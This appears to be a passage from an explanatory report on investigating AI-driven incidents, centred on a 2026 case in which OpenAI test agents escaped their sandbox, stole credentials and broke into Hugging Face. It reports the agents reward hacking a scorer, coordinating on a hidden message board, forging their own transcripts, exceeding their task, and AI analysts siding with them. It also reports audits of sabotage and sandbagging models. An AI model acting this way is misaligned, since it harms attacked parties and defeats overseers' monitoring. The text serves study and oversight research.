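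The same skill with code also helps attackers. Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent that made this comparison for popular web applications, located the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. Slammer appeared six months after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry appeared after 59 days. Administrators who are used to having that much time to install patches may no longer have it.

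Attackers' models also produce many attack programs that don't work. Hundreds appeared online after official patches for two flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, came out on 21 October, and defenders had to check each one.

Google's analysts could describe exploit_agent because its operator had left the server exposed to the internet, along with the scripts, the stolen data and a configuration file commented in Russian. The system was connected to both hosted and local models, so no single provider could have shut it down. The owners of the websites it attacked, many of which were apparently French, would have had only the traces left on their own servers, not the agents' code or prompts.

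## How was the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face reconstructed?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated using the traces the agents left, and OpenAI used its own records. The non-profits METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, worked from records that OpenAI showed them.

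The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages, then got into Hugging Face with login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

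### What Hugging Face recovered

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. By then the company had removed the intruder, closed the two routes the intruder had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. As with the 1988 worm, these repairs came before the attack had been explained. Hugging Face did not know which language model had been used, or whether it ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own computers.

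Hugging Face used language models to go through its log of more than 17,000 events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The company's own estimate is plausible, since an analyst who spent one minute on each of 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. But nobody timed a human team on the same log. The fuller account took another 11 days.

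Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused because the analysis required submitting thousands of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR's investigators later met the same filters when using an OpenAI model, but they were working at OpenAI, which could turn the filters off.

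The fuller account came out on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The account covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agent averaged about 163 actions an hour over that period.

Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's network. The agents had taken over somebody else's test application on a rented cloud server and used it as their base. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server. It then checked the commands in those logs against its own machines' records. The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent, and GLM-5.2 and other open models deciphered most of it.

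If the rented server had been cleaned up, Hugging Face would have had only its own records. Even with the logs, the company wrote of "the agent" in the singular, although about 700 agents took part. Many agents sharing one base and one set of stolen credentials probably look much like a single intruder to the victim.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems, which agents in the ExploitGym tests had also been attacking. At first nobody connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

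On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face also said that its investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident the next day.

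METR and Redwood's account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and let it continue | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 UTC | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | OpenAI |
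| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | Wijk and colleagues |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, model unknown | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies' evidence matches | OpenAI |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood start work at OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish their reports | Wijk and colleagues |

Naming the attacker took nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers and required evidence from two companies, each of which held half. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model, nobody would have called about the credentials.

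OpenAI could have found out earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service, so it took the service offline and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

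OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is easier to set a monitor to catch a past incident than a new one. The recipient also has to find the alert convincing, and whoever received the one on 27 June did not find it convincing.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them two collections of records.

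The first was a copy of the agents' message board. The agents were meant to work separately, but they had found a place in the package service where each could leave entries that the others could read. About 1.2 million of these entries were messages or fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The second was a set of transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this selection might be incomplete. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found by simply searching for the name of the message board. The investigators already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300.

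To find out how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the traffic. Because most transcripts lacked small pieces, they put their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a little over 90 percent. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up for them.

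OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. One agent with a large budget sent around a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents recruited those near the end of their runs to carry out experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who was writing, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

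Hugging Face had no way to see most of this, because the board was inside OpenAI's network.

The accounts mostly agree on the sequence. Wijk and colleagues put the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. They put the first command run there at about 16:00 and 16:07, respectively. Both inquiries drew on OpenAI's records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate decompilations of the Morris worm. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent posted two working Hugging Face credentials to the board on the morning of 10 July, but OpenAI reports 14. OpenAI's figure is probably better, since OpenAI could count the credentials themselves.

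At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Most of the attackers were already gone when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

### Stealing the answers or studying the scorer

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives the same motive and calls it "reward hacking", which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

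Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without hacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a second check in which a model would read each transcript and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for a way to fool this check, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier runs that would show how it worked.

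As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a check that wasn't running.

The evidence for this comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. AI analysts read the transcripts and labelled every reason they found.

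| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 and 89 total 186, at least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two reasons. The analysts also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about scoring. They did not have time to check the labels carefully.

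So Hugging Face was not exactly wrong. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. An intruder who wanted answers would have opened them, and so would one who wanted to see how other attempts had been graded. Investigators could not distinguish these motives using a log of the commands, but they can using the transcripts, as long as the written reasoning is a fair guide to what produced the behaviour, which it isn't always.

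How to prevent another attack depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, Hugging Face and the test's makers should hide the answers better. If they were worried about a scorer, OpenAI could tell agents how it will score them and remove impossible tasks.

Both inquiries traced the trouble to impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, or 269 to 359, are impossible by the intended route. Both figures can be right, because an agent might have found the flag for some of the "impossible" tasks through a different flaw, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it.

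From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack, and concluded, "We should continue." These findings contradict a heading in an early report by Fortune (2026), published on 29 July, which said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The passage under that heading reported that the models had merely been completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with the evidence.

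Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. One agent called the uploads to Hugging Face malicious and took no part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged this to be manipulation of a real person. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

One agent's transcript was not a reliable guide to what the other agents did, whereas one captured copy of Slammer was enough to predict what the other 75,000 would do. One agent refused, although it ran on one of the same two models as the rest. An analyst who had only that agent's transcript would have had an authentic record but drawn the wrong conclusion about nearly all the others.

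### When the record is false

Some agents altered the system that ran and recorded their commands, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. They think the true share is somewhat higher because their search missed a few cases they knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the board.

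All the false entries the investigators found were small trials, easy to spot once somebody looked. They searched for subtler ones and found none, but such a search would miss a good forgery. Their best argument against there being undetected forgeries is that crude trials are a long way from undetectable fakes, and they would expect to see attempts in between. This is fairly convincing, because the agents developed their methods together on the board and would have left intermediate versions in the messages and in the developers' own transcripts. However, the investigators admit that they didn't search the messages thoroughly for signs of more ambitious tampering.

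OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with that of Wijk and colleagues. The company writes that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues say that the false entries are in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they assume that a scorer would have read the same transcripts. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read some other record, or if the company meant only that no agent changed a log after it was written. OpenAI doesn't explain which in its report, though the answer matters to anyone relying on those monitors.

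The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. Agents had administrator access to the service that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't make the copy until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages in the earlier period, but they had no transcripts from the 19th. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the board before it was copied, but they can't rule it out.

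Morris's efforts to hide his worm slowed the analysts somewhat, but once they had a copy, they had the instructions it ran, despite his disguises. By contrast, a transcript of an AI agent's actions is recorded by a separate system, and in July the agents could reach part of that system.

The logs that Hugging Face took from the rented server are valuable for the same reason. They come from a different machine, so investigators can use them to check OpenAI's transcripts without relying on OpenAI.

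### Analysts that could not be trusted

Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, each about three-quarters of a word long. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them. A model could process them in six and a half minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators.

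Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers say they had to defer substantially to this analysis, because they could spot-check only a little and found both the transcripts and the analysis hard to follow.

The investigators caught several errors by their AI analysts. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a fourth to review the case, it suggested that the third might have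 been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

The last example is the most worrying. The investigators found that the model often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Unlike random mistakes, this habit would consistently make the agents look better than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about one in 20 of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have. They might have reduced the risk by having a different company's model repeat part of the work, as Spafford compared two decompilations of the Morris worm. Hugging Face did use another company's model, GLM-5.2, but it analysed different records.

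The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have made few of these errors. Nobody had the time, so the investigators report their findings with less confidence than they would in a simpler case.

### The model that nobody could run

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run the model behind the Hugging Face attack and watch it attack, as MIT's analysts could with the Morris worm. Wijk and colleagues could not prompt the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and barred research access.

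According to its report, the company had locked down the weights of the main models in that family by 23 July. On 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived, it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It then moved the saved versions into restricted storage, so the model still exists, under that one company's control.

OpenAI had good reason to do this, because the model had just helped break into another company and anyone who stole it could use it the same way. The MIT team withheld its source code for the worm in 1988 for a similar reason. But that team had already run the worm, and any infected site could still study its own copy.

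Without the model, investigators can establish what the agents did but can only guess what they would have done under other conditions. They can't remove the impossible tasks and rerun the test to see whether the break-in still happens, or tell the agents that nobody will read their transcripts and see whether they stop forging them. These would be simple experiments, like the one in which Hutchins changed a single setting on his test machine to find out what WannaCry's domain check did.

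OpenAI has run one experiment of this type. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested. If it was the research model, which did most of the damage, OpenAI must have done the work in the few days before it shut that model down. If it was another model, the result is encouraging about that model but only indirect evidence about the research model.

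### What METR wanted to ask

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate an incident in which AI agents misbehave. METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. The inquiry at OpenAI covered close equivalents of all six questions. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

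The proposal also had three questions that the inquiry left out:

- Was this part of a wider pattern of similar incidents?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did training produce the behaviour, and what could correct it?

These are closer to a root cause than anything in the other seven. Knowing the order of events helps Hugging Face, but someone has to examine the training to know whether the next model will behave the same way.

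OpenAI reviewed the reasoning in millions of its models' past runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, a model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also found that agents had learned to leave one another messages during training, and that these exchanges had become more serious over time. These findings are the most useful part of the company's report, but also the part outsiders have had the least chance to check. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it came out, and verifying it was outside their remit.

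The terms of access are open to objection because OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates and supplied the first set of transcripts. It also commented on the drafts and could remove any non-public information from the published text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the inquiry left out the message boards agents had used in May and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

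The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some quantities, details of how the research model had been trained and used, and part of an account of how the agents' machines crashed and restarted.

To address the worry about redactions, METR states on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR could have left this statement out to warn readers that something important was missing, without revealing what it was. This arrangement works only if readers trust that METR would have done so.

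METR took no payment apart from the free computing. It says that it depends on good relations with companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this. However honest the investigators are, this pressure remains the main weakness of any inquiry that a company can refuse to host.

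OpenAI improved METR's access whenever METR complained. It had planned one two-day visit but allowed three visits, supplied four times as many transcripts as at first, and turned off the filters that got in the way. Wijk and colleagues say that their understanding deepened substantially with each return visit. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July, as planned, they would have based their report on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

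### What the law requires

Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against breaking into computers, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Morris was the first person a jury convicted under that act. An appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter other people's computers without permission, not that he meant to cause damage. In OpenAI's case, no person seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. One of Schneier's readers replied that this looked more like recklessness and that the law wasn't written for it, which is probably why nobody is charging OpenAI.

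Laws written for AI deal mainly with reporting. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts might qualify, but the agents were apparently trying to deceive an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

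The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It also lets the European Commission request access to these models to evaluate them. However, the act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI says the research model was never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market but accounted for only about 5 percent of the attackers.

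Requirements to keep evidence are even weaker. The Californian law makes developers keep, for five years, whatever they redact from the safety documents they have to publish. Neither law clearly requires a developer to preserve the transcripts of an internal test, show them to the company its agents attacked, or let an outsider run the model. OpenAI kept its transcripts and invited investigators in, but it could probably have deleted the transcripts and turned investigators away without breaking either law.

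## Can a neural network be read as a program can?

In June 2022 Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that researchers could reverse engineer a neural network much as analysts reverse engineer a compiled program. In his comparison, the network's weights are like the program file, and its design is like the processor that runs the program. Its activations, the numbers it calculates while handling a particular input, are like the computer's memory.

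Much of this comparison holds, because the weights are fixed and anyone who has them can inspect each one. A researcher can also run the same input twice, change one number partway through the second run and see what difference it makes.

Olah also argued that a network's huge number of possible inputs does not make it impossible to understand, because its weights are a finite description of everything it will do. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can try them all. Nobody ran Slammer from each of the billions of clock readings it might have started with, either. Analysts read its 376 bytes, which covered every case. A network may have hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah pointed out that operating systems are also very large and that people often manage to understand them in the end. He expected understanding a network to be at least as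 hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

Unlike the toy worm's 40 07, a single weight can't be understood without knowing what the activations it connects represent. Olah compares this to the statement y = x + 5, which is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

Malware analysts also have to work out what a program's variables represent, because compiling it usually removes their names. But most bytes of memory hold one thing at a time, which gives the analyst somewhere to start. Some neurons, the individual units of a network, also respond to one thing, such as cars in a picture. Many respond to several unrelated things, which Olah called "a really tricky problem".

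### Three concepts in two neurons

A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must record three things about a text.

| The text is | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcastic | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers detect sarcasm by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in the "sarcastic" row and adding the results. A sarcastic text gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is about 1. French text and computer code both give about −0.5, and the network can ignore anything below zero.

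This works as long as the three properties seldom occur together. Sarcastic code scores 0.5 for both sarcasm and code, half the correct value. A text with all three properties leaves both neurons at zero. An analyst who watched only the first neuron would see its activation fall for sarcasm and for code, and might waste a long time looking for what the two have in common.

Researchers call these concepts, or the patterns that stand for them, features. They often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations, *h*, as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

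h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in the rewritten activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the *f*s to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could explain every text using a small amount of every feature. A larger λ gives explanations with fewer features that match the activations less well, and the researcher has to choose the balance.

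The patterns the autoencoder finds have no names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts in which a pattern is strong and guesses a label from them. Seeley's group also had to make up names for some of the Morris worm's routines, but they could read a routine's instructions first.

### Following one answer through the network

A list of features is like a list of a program's variables without the instructions that connect them. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to find the connections between features. The researchers build a "replacement model" by swapping some of the network's parts for imitations that are easier to interpret. They then run one prompt through it and draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature raised or lowered the others on the way to the answer.

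In 2025 Anthropic's researchers drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. For one graph, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital city to produce "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, so the researchers tested the graph by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

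This is good evidence that the model computed the state as a separate step. But the researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They later explained that one reason for the failures is that the graphs leave out how the network selects which earlier words to take information from, which for many prompts is the main thing to explain.

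Even a successful graph describes a model's behaviour on only one prompt, whereas Maiffret's six steps described every run of Slammer. In 1988 the MIT team aimed to check its C code by compiling it and comparing the result with the worm. Researchers have no equivalent check for a graph, because the replacement model only approximates the original, so they have to rely on experiments like the one with California.

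### Turning activations into words

Some methods ignore the mechanism and translate activations directly into language. A simple one is the logit lens. A language model's last step converts its final activations into a score for each possible next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers, to show which tokens would score highest at that point.

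In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented an improved version called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way, so it produces nonsense in the earlier ones. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations would change the final activations, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a grid of numbers, *J*, for each layer:

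J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

To read an activation *h*, researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the network's last step. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. *J* is averaged over many prompts because a single prompt would mix up what the model is ready to say in general with what it does on that prompt.

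When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers compare such unspoken words to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a theory that the brain can report and reason with only a small, shared part of the information it processes. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They take no position on whether this has anything to do with subjective experience.

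The lens is most interesting to an analyst when the words it shows don't match the model's behaviour. In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. An analyst who suspected that the toy worm activates on the 13th would set the test machine's clock forward. Removing the representations is a similar check for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

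The lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It also misses most features. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is some reassurance that the results aren't peculiar to Claude. But an analyst can't work out from a word like "trick" which programs the model will sabotage, the way they could from a worm's instructions.

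A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of a model to describe its activations in full sentences. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close, the description must contain much of the activation's information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the first copy is a complete language model, so it can add things that it inferred and that were never in the activation. Its descriptions do include invented details. Researchers can check statements about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such way to check statements about how the model reasoned.

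### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test these tools with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

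That result is better than the difficulty of reading weights would suggest, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that auditors with earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, had not managed it without access to the training data. Training data is the closest thing a neural network has to its author's notes, which reverse engineers work without. Auditors who used natural language autoencoders solved the same game without the data. Anthropic developed both the game and that method, so an outside group's attempt would be more convincing.

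*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor held test conversations with all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without knowing how each model had been trained.

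He got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company at more than 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model. Two hours for 2,100 transcripts is less than four seconds each, so he mainly read those that the automated auditor had scored as most worrying. In one, a user asked the model to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for deception. As its fix, the model made the program's checks return nothing.

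Two hours is less time than any full decoding of a worm described so far took, although the automated conversations seem to have taken place beforehand. The saboteurs were easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide. But the harmless models misbehaved in small ways, which made the task harder than it would be with Anthropic's commercial models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave its auditors a harder task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. One group prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. A second group of three or four people had a combined 160 hours to identify the sandbaggers.

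They classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would typically get two or three right.

The first group trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked like honest ones. It also gave harmless models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. These habits misled the people who read the transcripts. They also misled linear probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in activations, although the probes correctly flagged one sandbagger.

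A reader can usually tell from a program's code whether it lacks an ability or has it but is set not to use it. In the toy worm, the beep and the condition for sounding it are separate instructions. A sandbagging model also has such a condition, since a secret password restores its full performance, but the condition is spread across the model's weights, as it is in IBM's DeepLocker.

The second group did restore every sandbagger's full performance with one method, training the model on a single correct answer from the test in question. But the same training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors, which they say is too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed in general.

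### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the game Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, mainly because it stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

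Pooling helped about as much as four independent attempts would have if someone could always recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of the four would succeed is 1 − 0.87⁴, or about 43 percent. Both figures may be too high because the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, and they warn that the results may not be representative.

AuditBench provides more variety. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or flattering only Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to reveal it, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

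| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Fragments for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the audited model, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
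| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to the weights. When a model continues a fragment of text outside the chat format, it may reveal something it would conceal as an assistant. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confession.

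In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI regulation, and the auditor found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 without the autoencoder. But the auditor succeeded in 15 attempts when a helper model wrote the opening words of the replies. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the behaviour (faking solutions to impossible coding problems), but the auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles.

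These success rates also leave room for many false findings. The auditor made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right, so a successful audit could still give the developer nine false leads. Shifting activations towards honesty made this worse, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time of the study, so a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that agents may learn to use the tools more effectively.

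*Pando* (2026) raises a different problem with earlier experiments. The auditors in those experiments could ask the model as many questions as they liked and often got the answer that way, so it is hard to tell whether looking inside the network helped. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor brings out of a model can depend on the background material it has, such as a real codebase. Two honest auditors with different files could therefore disagree about the same model.

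Auditors have also examined models in which nobody had planted a flaw. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and the researchers attributed many of these cases to overeagerness. Nobody has a complete list of the ways these models misbehave, so nobody can calculate how many kinds of misbehaviour the 17 jobs missed.

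### Back to the training data

Fully explaining an AI-driven harm would require finding out how training produced it. Analysts of the Morris worm did not need to do this, because Morris wrote its instructions directly and they could see the resulting program.

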